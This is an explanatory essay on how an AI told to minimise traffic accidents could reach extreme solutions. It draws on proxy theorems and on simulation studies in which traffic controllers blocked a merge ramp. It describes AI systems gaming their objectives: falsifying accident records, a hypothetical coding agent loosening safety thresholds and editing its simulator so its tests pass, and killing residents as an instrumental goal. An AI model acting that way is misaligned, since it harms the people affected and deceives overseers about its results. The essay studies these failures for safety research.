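# Could an AI told to minimise traffic accidents turn to extreme solutions, and could its developers rule them out?

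## The traffic example and the two questions it raises

The traffic example is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people might prevent it. People use it to argue that a harmless-sounding objective can favour a drastic plan. In the example, a city gives an AI system the job of minimising traffic accidents. The surest way to have no traffic accidents is to have no traffic, or no people, so a system that ranked plans only by the number of accidents might choose one that every resident would reject.

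Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for AI harm that nobody intended, and notes that a system can do its task well and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, likewise lists a wrong objective as one cause of "accidents" in machine learning. Unintended harm from an AI's efforts to prevent traffic accidents would therefore count as an accident in the sense AI researchers use.

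### A ladder of plans

Suppose the city has 10,000 accidents a year. The system might consider plans like these (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Accidents per year | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limits and rebuild the worst junctions | 7,000 | Longer journeys, the cost of the works |
| Ban private cars | 2,000 | How many people get to work |
| Immobilise every vehicle | Almost 0 | Ambulances, buses, food deliveries |
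| Leave nobody alive | 0, permanently | Everything people care about |

Road engineers already lower speed limits and rebuild junctions. Banning cars is more contentious, though the aim behind it is respectable enough. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) called for planning for a world in which no car kills anyone, whether or not a computer is driving. Immobilising every vehicle would be an *extreme solution*, meaning a plan that scores very well on the objective but that the people who set the objective would reject as drastic or absurd. What counts as extreme therefore depends on those people, and a car-free centre that is popular in one city could be unacceptable in another.

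The deaths in the catastrophic plan would barely affect its score. Killing someone on purpose is not a traffic accident, so the deaths would not count against the plan. Immobilising every vehicle would already bring the number of accidents close to zero, so killing people would help only by guarding against someone getting a car started again. Whether a search would go that far for so small a gain depends on the mathematics of optimisation.

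The AI could also reach the same outcome indirectly, because people would resist losing their vehicles. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that an AI with no dislike of humans might still find that wiping them out was the most efficient way to prevent opposition, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. Killing people would then be an *instrumental goal*, something a system pursues only because it helps with another goal.

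The system could also falsify the accident record without changing anything on the roads. It could delete the police reports, reducing the recorded total from 10,000 to 0, or lower the total by redefining "accident" to exclude collisions without injuries. Whether this solves anything depends on exactly what the city asked for. If the objective refers to accidents themselves, the plan fails completely. But the system's score has to come from somewhere, and if it comes from a database, falsifying the record may be the easiest plan available.

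### Objective, optimiser, proxy and constraint

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes. A route planner minimises a cost, while a system that learns by trial and error maximises a reward. Russell points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work this way too. The *stated objective* is the goal as someone gives it to the system, here "minimise the number of traffic accidents". The *intended goal* is what that person wanted, including conditions they left unsaid, such as that people still get to work, ambulances still run and everyone stays alive.

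An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible plans for one that scores highly on its objective. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes the parts of an optimiser using an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. If the broom were a computer program, it would need a set of available actions, a way to predict how high each action will score, and a search that returns a high-scoring one. The search does not have to find the best action, because there may not be time to evaluate them all.

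The traffic system has the same parts. If *A* is the set of plans open to it and *N* is the number of accidents, it looks for the plan *a* in *A* that minimises the expected number of accidents, E[*N* | *a*]. The formula accounts for residents only as people who might have accidents. Mickey's scoring function likewise left out other things he cares about. Soares stresses that when the broom floods the place, it is following its program, if anything too well, rather than rebelling against it.

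A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The number of accidents in the police database is a decent proxy for safe travel as long as nobody optimises it too hard. *Specification gaming* means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. When a system learns to do this in training, researchers also call it reward hacking. Falsifying the record would be a clear case of specification gaming if the stated objective were to minimise recorded accidents.

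A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet however well it scores, for example that the city must keep at least 95% of its present journeys. A penalty only subtracts points for each lost journey, so a large enough drop in accidents can outweigh the losses. However, a constraint covers only what the developers thought to write down.

### What "collision avoidance" leaves out

People leave some of their preferences unsaid even when the machine is a single car and they have every reason to be careful. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how humans and robots interact, told Quanta Magazine that if you asked anyone on the street what they want their autonomous car to do, they would answer "Collision avoidance". But she added that people have a bunch of other preferences. A car built for extreme safety goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh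 has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that has stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind.

The stalled car is a real, small-scale version of the immobilised city, since both avoid collisions by standing still. But it is weaker evidence of a faulty objective than it first seems. A car that stops for a plastic bag may have a good objective and software that failed to recognise the bag as harmless. With better recognition, it might have driven on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against inferring a faulty objective from this kind of behaviour, and separates failures of specification (the objective was wrong), learning (the system did not acquire the behaviour its designers wanted) and execution (it performed badly in use). The slow, jerky ride is a more likely example of a specification failure.

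Engineers know this, and give cars other goals besides avoiding collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) divides the rewards that researchers use for driving into safety, progress towards the destination, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. These objectives conflict, and the designer has to combine them into one number. An instruction to "minimise accidents" keeps only the safety objective.

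### Three systems that fit the description

"An AI told to minimise traffic accidents" could mean at least three different machines, and much of the disagreement about the example comes from people switching between them. Many automated devices are none of the three. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that runs a procedure without having a clean floor as a goal, so it will smear a kitten's mess across the living room. A traffic light on a timer also runs a procedure without optimising anything.

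Designers can use reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets traffic signals or steers a car. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. It is given the reward but not the instruction "minimise traffic accidents". It has no representation of what the city meant, so it cannot correct a badly chosen reward. The actions available to it are also very limited. A signal controller can only change the lights, so the closest it can come to abolishing traffic is to hold every light at red.

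**A language-model agent** is a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, with tools that let it search, write and run code, send messages or edit files. Its stated objective is a sentence. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which no sensible person proposes preventing accidents by killing people. But the agent may not act on that background knowledge, and it is not obvious that it "optimises" the sentence in the way the controller's training optimises a reward. What it can do depends on its access. An agent with write access to the accident database could already falsify the record, but it could not immobilise the city's cars unless someone had connected it to them or it found its own way in.

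Most of the philosophical literature concerns **a planner far more capable than people**, which remains hypothetical. It models the whole world, considers any plan, and can carry out the one it picks even if people resist. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine it as a "Golem Genie" with two properties: superpower, which lets it reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and literalness, which makes it follow its exact specification where a person would use common sense. They say outright that they do not mean today's reinforcement learners.

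The other machines can also be compared on those two properties, literalness and power. The controller is completely literal but has almost no power. The language-model agent has considerably more power, but it is unclear how literal it is. The plan that leaves nobody alive requires a single system that is both very literal and very powerful, whereas falsifying a record or turning a row of lights red takes very little power. So a misbehaving signal controller can show that a bad reward produces bad behaviour, but not that a superhuman planner would interpret its instructions as literally.

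### Where the example comes from

The traffic example has no known author, though similar examples are easier to date. It circulates in several forms as a teaching aid. In one, an unsigned quiz question on the learning site 1cademy, a city's AI minimises congestion by shutting down the power grid at peak hours.

The oldest example involving a car is Jack Williamson's science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, published in the magazine *Astounding* in 1947. Robots called humanoids arrive in town under a Prime Directive to serve people and guard them from harm. When the hero drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and politely explains that driving is "really much too dangerous for human beings", and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel. The humanoids pursue safety in general rather than a low accident count, and they replace drivers rather than remove cars,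 but they also turn to an extreme solution. According to the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky considered the novel that followed the best nontechnical description of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

In a 1984 passage quoted by Muehlhauser and Helm, Minsky warned that the wider the range of methods we let servants choose from, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. This is more exact than "be careful what you wish for", because it places the danger in the size of the set *A* as much as in the wording of the goal. It also explains why the same instruction is harmless for a signal controller and alarming for a planner that can do anything. Minsky doubted that better wording would solve the problem, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous", so Sadigh's people on the street may not have a complete list of preferences to give.

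In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its standard name, *perverse instantiation*, which means finding a way to satisfy a goal that violates the intentions of the people who set it. *Extinction Risks from AI* gives the example of an AI that must maximise the number of smiling humans and notices that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy its specification even better. Bostrom distinguished this from *infrastructure profusion*, where the AI meets the goal as intended but does damage through the resources it uses. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips, makes them, and then works forever to become more certain that there are ten. The catastrophic solutions in the traffic example can be of either kind. Eliminating people to prevent accidents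 is perverse instantiation, while immobilising the cars and then taking over the world to keep them that way would be closer to infrastructure profusion.

In the examples closest to the traffic case, a system removes a problem by removing the people who have it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) repeats the case of an AI whose objective is to minimise human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, its best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible. Muehlhauser and Helm give the same argument, citing a 1958 philosophy paper. The argument began as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the ethical theory that reducing suffering is what matters. In a medical version from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, an algorithm drives cancer rates to zero with a drug that kills its users before they are old enough to develop the disease.

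In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) imagine a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible", and ask whether it would drive at 125 mph and put pedestrians at risk. In the physicist Max Tegmark's version, the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The passenger asks for speed and forgets to mention safety, whereas the city in the traffic example asks only for safety and forgets that people still need to travel.

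Dietterich and Horvitz use the traffic example to introduce their answer to the problem it raises. They write that an AI system that deals with people must reason about what those people intend, judge whether most people would find the behaviour normal or reasonable, and know when to stop and "ask for directions". In 2015, these abilities were research goals.

### Two claims

Nearly everyone who hears the example can suggest a fix, such as telling the AI not to hurt anyone or not letting it control the cars. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, who collected the paperclip and cancer stories among others in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), complained that they all seemed "kind of silly" because each left an obvious opening for "but why wouldn't you just ...". The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly objected that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough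 to set it loose like that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, considers the proposal to make avoiding everything unacceptable one of the AI's goals, but doubts that this would work, because the safety goal would very likely conflict with the main one and a capable system would look for loopholes in it.

People disagree about two separate claims here. The first is that the stated objective *favours* extreme solutions, so that a system searching hard for few accidents will tend to arrive at them. The second is that developers can *exclude* such solutions before the system acts, and can have good grounds for believing that they have done so. The example's critics make this second claim, and its users mostly deny it. Someone can accept that the objective favours an empty road and still think exclusion is easy, which is roughly the position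 behind the "why wouldn't you just" reply. If the objective did not favour extreme solutions in any system that people actually build, exclusion would matter much less.

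## Why the literal best solution is an extreme one

Anyone can check the claim that the stated objective favours extreme solutions on an example small enough to solve by hand.

### A city with two dials

Imagine a city whose residents drive *D* million kilometres a day at an average speed of *v* km/h, and suppose that the number of accidents a day is

*N* = 0.002 × *D* × *v*²

The formula and figures in this example are invented, but they follow a plausible pattern in which more driving brings more accidents and faster driving brings disproportionately more. When the city's drivers cover 20 million kilometres a day at 50 km/h, the city has 100 accidents a day.

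If a system controls both *D* and *v* and its objective is to make *N* as small as possible, it can keep improving the result by reducing either one until traffic stops. At 25 km/h the city has 25 accidents a day, at 5 km/h it has one, and at a standstill it has none. Cutting the distance to zero works equally well. Either way, the best solution is an immobilised city, because the formula gives no value to travel.

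So put in a reason. Hold the distance at 20 million kilometres, value an hour of travel time at 10 euros, and count each accident as a loss of 50,000 euros. Driving 20 million kilometres at speed *v* takes 20/*v* million hours, which cost 200/*v* million euros. The accidents cost 0.002 × *v*² million euros. The total daily cost, in millions of euros, is then

200/*v* + 0.002 × *v*²

The first term grows as traffic slows down, and the second grows as it speeds up. The total is lowest where a small change in speed adds as much to one term as it takes from the other. This happens when *v*³ = 50,000, so *v* is about 37 km/h.

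| Speed (km/h) | Accidents per day | Cost of accidents (€ million) | Cost of time (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 37 | 55 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 26 | 27 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |

The answer was moderate because it counted the value of people's time, which the original objective left out. A system that minimised accidents alone would slow traffic to zero, passing 37 km/h on the way. Residents would gain from every reduction down to 37 km/h. Further reductions would erode that gain, and below about 26 km/h residents would be worse off than at the start. Someone who watched the first few months would probably conclude that the objective was a good one.

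Safety and travel time do conflict. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, point out that speed bumps that slow urban traffic from 50 to 30 km/h lengthen journeys by 66%. They work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and use the figure to argue for automatic braking that does not disrupt the flow of traffic.

The repaired formula still has a gap, which is hidden while *D* is fixed at 20. At 37 km/h every kilometre costs about 41 cents in time and accidents, and the formula doesn't include any benefit from travelling. If the system could choose *D* again, it would choose zero. Adding a fixed benefit of 50 cents per kilometre would send *D* to the opposite extreme, because every extra kilometre would produce a net gain of 9 cents and the system would add as much driving as it could. A moderate answer requires a benefit that shrinks as driving increases.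 The first kilometres carry ambulances and food and are worth far more than 41 cents, while the last are worth less, so the best *D* is the point in between where the benefit of another kilometre falls to 41 cents.

Planners debate milder ways of reducing *D*. Leach and Griffin (2020), in *All Vehicle Traffic Imposes Danger. Vision Zero Requires Vehicle Travel Reduction Policies*, want road-safety policy to reduce driving, though not to eliminate it, because all vehicle travel imposes some risk. But casualties can also fall because of a change that nobody wanted. TransportXtra's *Vision Zero* criticises British officials for crediting safety measures when casualties fall, although casualties also fall when people abandon the street, for instance when children stop walking to school.

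### Why omitted variables go to extremes

Russell (2014) described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas.

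This happens because the system gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. If giving up a million journeys prevents one accident, a system that counts only accidents will give them up, and it will do the same to prevent the next accident. This happens often rather than always, because only some omitted things compete with the objective, as journeys do. The colour of the town hall has nothing to do with accidents, so it would stay as it is. Traffic noise, which the objective also omits, would fall as the cars slowed down.

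Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem. They describe the world by *L* attributes that a person values, such as safety, mobility and clean air. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* of the world is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are used up, more of one thing means less of another.
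- A robot receives a proxy for the person's utility. The proxy rises with *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and ignores the rest.
- Each attribute has a minimum that it cannot fall below.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches the highest value the world allows.

Their first result is that if this process settles on a state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose the robot is scored only on safety and has settled on a state where mobility is still above its minimum. It could reduce mobility slightly and use what that frees to raise safety slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher score, so the robot could not have settled on the old one.

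A minimum might still be tolerable, so the main theorem concerns when the outcome will be worse than any given level of utility *u*. It requires that, for every *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* is *compact*. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to *u* or below, provided that the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. They also prove that where the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy for which the result does not hold.

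The proof of the main direction starts with the set of all feasible states worth at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that one of them, *s*\*, has the highest proxy score in the set. Trading a little of an ignored attribute in *s*\* for a little of a counted one gives a feasible state with a higher score. Since *s*\* has the highest score of any state worth at least *u*, every state that scores higher must be worth less than *u*. A robot that keeps raising its score towards the maximum will eventually score higher than *s*\*, leaving the person below *u*. The argument makes no assumption about how the robot searches.

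Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the system optimises only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the system optimises. Utility follows the same curve in the city that slows its traffic from 50 km/h to a standstill.

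Two of the main theorem's assumptions fit traffic badly. In the model the robot can always gain a little more of what it counts, whereas accidents cannot fall below zero. Once there are none, stripping the city of everything else gains nothing, unless it makes it more certain that there will be none. Mobility also has a minimum, at which nobody goes anywhere. That would be terrible for a city but not arbitrarily bad, so that part of the theorem does not carry over. The simpler result, that ignored attributes fall to their minimum, does carry over as long as there are accidents left to prevent, and it is enough to produce the immobilised city.

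The theorem also depends on nobody intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot has to leave the ignored attributes as they are, every gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility, and vice versa. They also show that improvement is guaranteed if people keep revising the objective, provided that the proxy covers whatever people currently care about most, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. City officials who checked the total cost after every cut of 5 km/h would see it fall until 35 km/h and rise at 30, and they would go back to 35. This would work only if they measured lost time and the system let them change its objective.

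Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem from the designer's side. They calculate how much a designer would have to convey about human preferences to make an objective safe. Their result concerns fixed objectives that score only outcomes, given to a system capable enough to find the policy with the highest score. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is no higher than what a policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve. The information required, in bits, is at least

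(1 / *p*) × *K*

where *p* is the chance, for the most attainable outcome, that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. *K* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by *p* makes the requirement much larger, because the system may be unable to reach any particular safe outcome and needs a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

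I would not be the only reader to balk at this number.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but human preferences are related. Someone who learns that stranding ambulances is bad can reasonably guess that stranding fire engines is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to outcomes that fall into groups, where a system generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups, but they concede that this is unlikely ever to hold exactly. The bound is better evidence about a system whose only information about people's preferences is its objective than about one trained on much of what people have written.

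### Each wording has its own extreme

A city could instead minimise accidents per kilometre. Emptying the streets would then no longer help, because *N*/*D* in the formula is 0.002 × *v*², which doesn't depend on *D*. Slowing the traffic would still help, so suppose the city also requires a speed of 50 km/h, which gives it 5 accidents per million kilometres. The system can still lower the rate by sending empty driverless cars round a quiet motorway that has only 0.1 accidents per million kilometres. If these cars add 180 million kilometres a day, they also add 18 accidents. The city's daily total rises from 100 to 118, while its rate falls by 88%, from 5 to 0.59 per million kilometres.

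If the objective is the number of *recorded* accidents, the easiest plan is again to falsify the records, as people already do. In 2004 China introduced a safety programme with "death ceilings", and an official whose area exceeded its ceiling could lose a promotion. The economists Ray Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the programme and, according to the American Economic Association, think it highly likely that officials manipulated the reporting of deaths to stay under the limit. *China traffic deaths higher than police say*, a 2011 Associated Press story in the Jamaica Observer, reported research that put the country's traffic deaths far above the police figures. Police can undercount deaths for innocent reasons, so the gap alone does not prove tampering. The ceilings are better evidence because officials had a number to meet and control over how it was reported.

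If the AI is told to minimise deaths instead of accidents, its developers have to define which deaths count. Road statistics commonly include a victim only if they die within 30 days of the crash, so a system with control of the hospitals could lower the figure by keeping dying patients on life support until day 31. It would also have no reason to prevent crashes that leave people paralysed. Sweden's Vision Zero policy, adopted in 1997, avoids this second problem by targeting serious injuries as well as deaths. This has changed how engineers build junctions. Roundabouts tend to have more crashes than traffic lights but much milder ones, so they do worse on a count of accidents and better on a count of deaths and serious injuries. A better target improves decisions like that one, but this doesn't show that an AI could safely minimise the new number without limit.

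Marklund and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This leads to fewer outages but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

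Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is associated with the idea that such results are systematic, which is called *edge instantiation*. The plan that scores highest on an objective tends to lie at an edge of the space of possible plans, where it looks weird to the people who wrote the objective. *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia-style page on the subject, explains why the smiling pictures in the earlier example would be microscopic. A system that maximises the number of pictures has limited matter to work with, so it makes each one as small as possible, even though the objective doesn't specify a size.

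This is a stronger claim than that instructions are ambiguous. A system that picked at random among the things that count as "reducing accidents" would usually pick something ordinary, such as a new pedestrian crossing, because most of the things people think of are ordinary. An optimiser instead picks the plan with the highest score, and an empty road scores far better than a pedestrian crossing. If developers forbid the empty road, the next-highest score may well belong to another extreme plan, as a later section discusses. Edge instantiation remains a hypothesis about advanced systems, and the page describes it as much less severe in weaker ones.

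### Why asking for "few enough" need not help

Perhaps the city should ask for few enough accidents, say no more than 50 a day, rather than the fewest possible. Aiming for a good-enough outcome rather than the best one is called *satisficing*. Under this objective, a day with 50 accidents or fewer scores 1 and any other day scores 0, so cutting accidents from 50 to 10 doesn't raise the system's score.

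However, accidents happen partly by chance, and the system controls only the odds. Assume that the daily number varies around the average given by the formula in the way that independent random events do (a Poisson distribution). The chance of meeting the target is then:

| Speed (km/h) | Average accidents per day | Chance of 50 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 49 | 59% |
| 30 | 36 | 98.9% |
| 25 | 25 | 99.9997% |
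| 0 | 0 | 100% |

An engineer would stop at 30 km/h or a little below. A system that maximises its expected score has no reason to stop there, or at 25, because 100% is more than 99.9997%. The city has capped the score, but the system still maximises the probability of reaching the cap. The agent that never finishes checking its ten paperclips has the same problem. So does the enchanted broom, which, as Soares points out, might keep adding water to a full cauldron in case there is a leak.

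The same reasoning separates the two worst plans in the original ladder, immobilising every vehicle and killing everyone. Suppose that after the vehicles have stopped, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the residents will get them running again for ten years. At 100 accidents a day, that is an expected 365 accidents. Killing everyone would prevent them without making the score worse in any other way. A perfect optimiser would therefore choose to kill everyone even if the chance were one in a billion. A real search might miss so small a difference, or be unable to tell it from an error in its estimates.

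*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* begins by doubting Russell's claim for goals of this modest kind. It imagines an AI that makes widgets and has five policies to choose from. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15, innovative methods 30, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises widgets will favour the last policy. One that aims for 15 seems to have no use for it, since efficient production already gives the right number. But let the score be −(*w* − 15)², where *w* is the number of widgets. The expected score is then

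−Var(*w*) − (E[*w*] − 15)²

The second term penalises missing the target on average, and the AI can remove that penalty by doing its job properly. The first term penalises unpredictability. To reduce it, the AI needs control over whatever might disturb production, which could mean building excess capacity, taking over the supply chain or removing people who might interfere. If a city asked for exactly 50 accidents a day, the system could improve its score by staging crashes on quiet days.

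Another design, called a satisficer, carries out the first plan it finds with at least a 99.9% chance of success, instead of searching for the best one. Driving at 25 km/h would qualify, but so would immobilising every vehicle. *Edge instantiation* points out that some other part of the system may then decide between such plans, such as a subroutine that saves disk space. That subroutine could favour "stop everything", which takes much less space to store than a list of speed limits for 4,000 streets. Still, this objection is weaker than the one against maximising. It shows that a satisficer *could* choose an extreme plan, not that anything pushes it towards one, and a satisficer that considered ordinary plans first would normally stop at one of those. The SatisfIA research project, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, is trying to build agents along these lines,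 whose goals are constraints to satisfy rather than a function to maximise.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the system searches well enough to find the extreme plan. A system that can test only a few small changes to the speed limit might lower it from 50 to 40 km/h and stop there, which would benefit everyone. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little the designer conveys about people's preferences, there is some objective and some level of optimisation at which the system does better than a policy chosen in ignorance of those preferences, provided that the policies which look equally good in ignorance are not all equally good in fact. The system must depart only moderately from such a policy in pursuit of a higher score. The theorem establishes that some level of optimisation is high enough to help and low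 enough to avoid catastrophe, but a designer would still have to find it.

A weak search gives more protection when the extreme plan is harder to find. Holding every traffic light at red is a single setting, which trial and error could find in an afternoon. One controller in a traffic simulator learned to keep cars from merging onto a motorway, which did not take great intelligence. A plan to kill everyone in a city would have thousands of steps, most of which would not improve the score on their own, so a system that improves its score through small changes would be very unlikely to find it.

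The argument also fails if the available actions are mild enough. Suppose the law lets the system set speeds only between 30 and 50 km/h. A system that minimises accidents will choose 30, which is extreme in the mathematical sense because it is at the edge of the permitted range, but is not an extreme solution. The total cost is about 8.5 million euros a day, higher than at 37 km/h but lower than the 9 million the city started with. Russell's point about variables going to extreme values still holds, but the result is harmless because the law sets a reasonable lower limit.

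Finally, the objective may already include what matters. The price does not have to be exact. If the city counted each accident as a loss of 100,000 euros, twice the original figure, the best speed would fall from 37 to 29 km/h. Even a figure a hundred times too high would give about 8 km/h, which is far too slow, but traffic would still move. In this example, a badly wrong price on people's time does less damage than no price at all. In the 2022 essay, Russell accepts fixed objectives where people can completely and correctly specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. For a system that only sets speed limits, the relevant things are perhaps accidents, travel time, noise and fumes, and economists have put prices on all of them. A system that could do anything in the city would need a price for everything in it.

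## What traffic controllers trained in simulation have done

Researchers have trained traffic controllers in simulation that arrived at an extreme solution nobody had suggested, even though the controllers could only accelerate or brake a few cars and so had few ways to go wrong. In a simulator, nobody gets hurt, and the researchers can calculate how far the result fell short of the intended goal.

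### Cars that stopped merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used Flow, a program for training self-driving cars in simulated traffic. Most of Flow's cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when too close to the car in front. A neural network drives the rest. It receives the positions and speeds of its own cars and the cars directly ahead and behind, and controls only how hard each of its cars accelerates or brakes. In one scenario, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy motorway.

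The researchers wrote two reward formulas. The first, the "true reward", represented the intended goal and rose when commutes were shorter and cars accelerated less. The second, a proxy, replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. The researchers trained networks of different sizes on the proxy, then scored the results with the true reward.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp, which stranded the passengers but raised the average speed because cars on the motorway no longer had to brake for merging cars.

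An invented example shows why this scored well. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 80 km/h. If it stays where it is, the other ten travel at 100 km/h and the average across all eleven is 91. Over 2 km, each of the ten drivers saves 18 seconds, but the driver on the ramp never gets onto the motorway. With only three cars on the motorway, blocking the ramp would lower the average to 75, so it raises the average only when motorway cars heavily outnumber ramp cars.

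A stationary car also counts as 0 km/h whether it has waited a minute or a day. Its commute time keeps growing, but the proxy doesn't include it, so commute time is an example of Russell's omitted variable going to an extreme.

Pan and colleagues worried most about how suddenly this happened. They varied the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the merging scenario, the true reward dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size, as the behaviour switched from merging to blocking. They call this a *phase transition*. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging properly and had little reason to expect larger networks to behave differently.

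Braking is about the simplest thing a network can learn, so the small networks could presumably have represented the blocking plan too, but training didn't lead them to it. Size may therefore matter in this experiment mainly because larger networks search better. Pan and colleagues also made the controller more capable by letting it choose its acceleration more precisely. The proxy score stayed roughly the same and the true reward fell.

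### Nine flawed rewards

Average speed was one of nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested. The others covered other traffic problems, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and an Atari game. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell because the networks' behaviour changed suddenly.

They sort the flaws into three types. A proxy has the wrong *weights* if it includes the right things but misjudges their importance, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly when the city wants to cut carbon emissions. It has the wrong *concept* if it measures something else in place of what people want, as when average speed replaces commute time. It has the wrong *scope* if it covers only part of the system. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways could push the congestion onto local streets. The four traffic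 proxies turned out as follows:

| Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Some flawed proxies did no harm. In the Atari game, the player flies a plane over a river and normally scores by destroying enemies. One proxy instead rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and also earned more points under the normal scoring. Some of the agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. Another Atari proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Using larger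 networks with this proxy did no harm, but training for longer lowered the true reward.

The total of five depends on what counts as harm. In the insulin case, the true reward was the patient's expected costs and the proxy was a measure of health risk. The larger network reduced the health risk but increased the costs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same insulin simulator but treated health as the goal and cost as the flawed proxy. The merging case is less debatable, since drivers don't want to be stuck on a ramp. Pan and colleagues set out to build flawed proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong.

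Pan and colleagues tested two ways developers might spot a bad proxy or a bad controller in advance. They first checked whether each proxy rose and fell with the true reward, but found a positive correlation even in the harmful cases, except for average speed in the merging scenario. They also tested three programs that compared an unknown controller's actions with those of a small, trusted one. In the ramp-blocking case, the programs had a 53%, 55% and 71% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad controller as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

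### A penalty for departing from human driving

Laidlaw and colleagues returned to the merging scenario with a new definition of reward hacking. It compares a trained policy with a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving. For traffic, the base policy was a network that imitates the simulated human drivers. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

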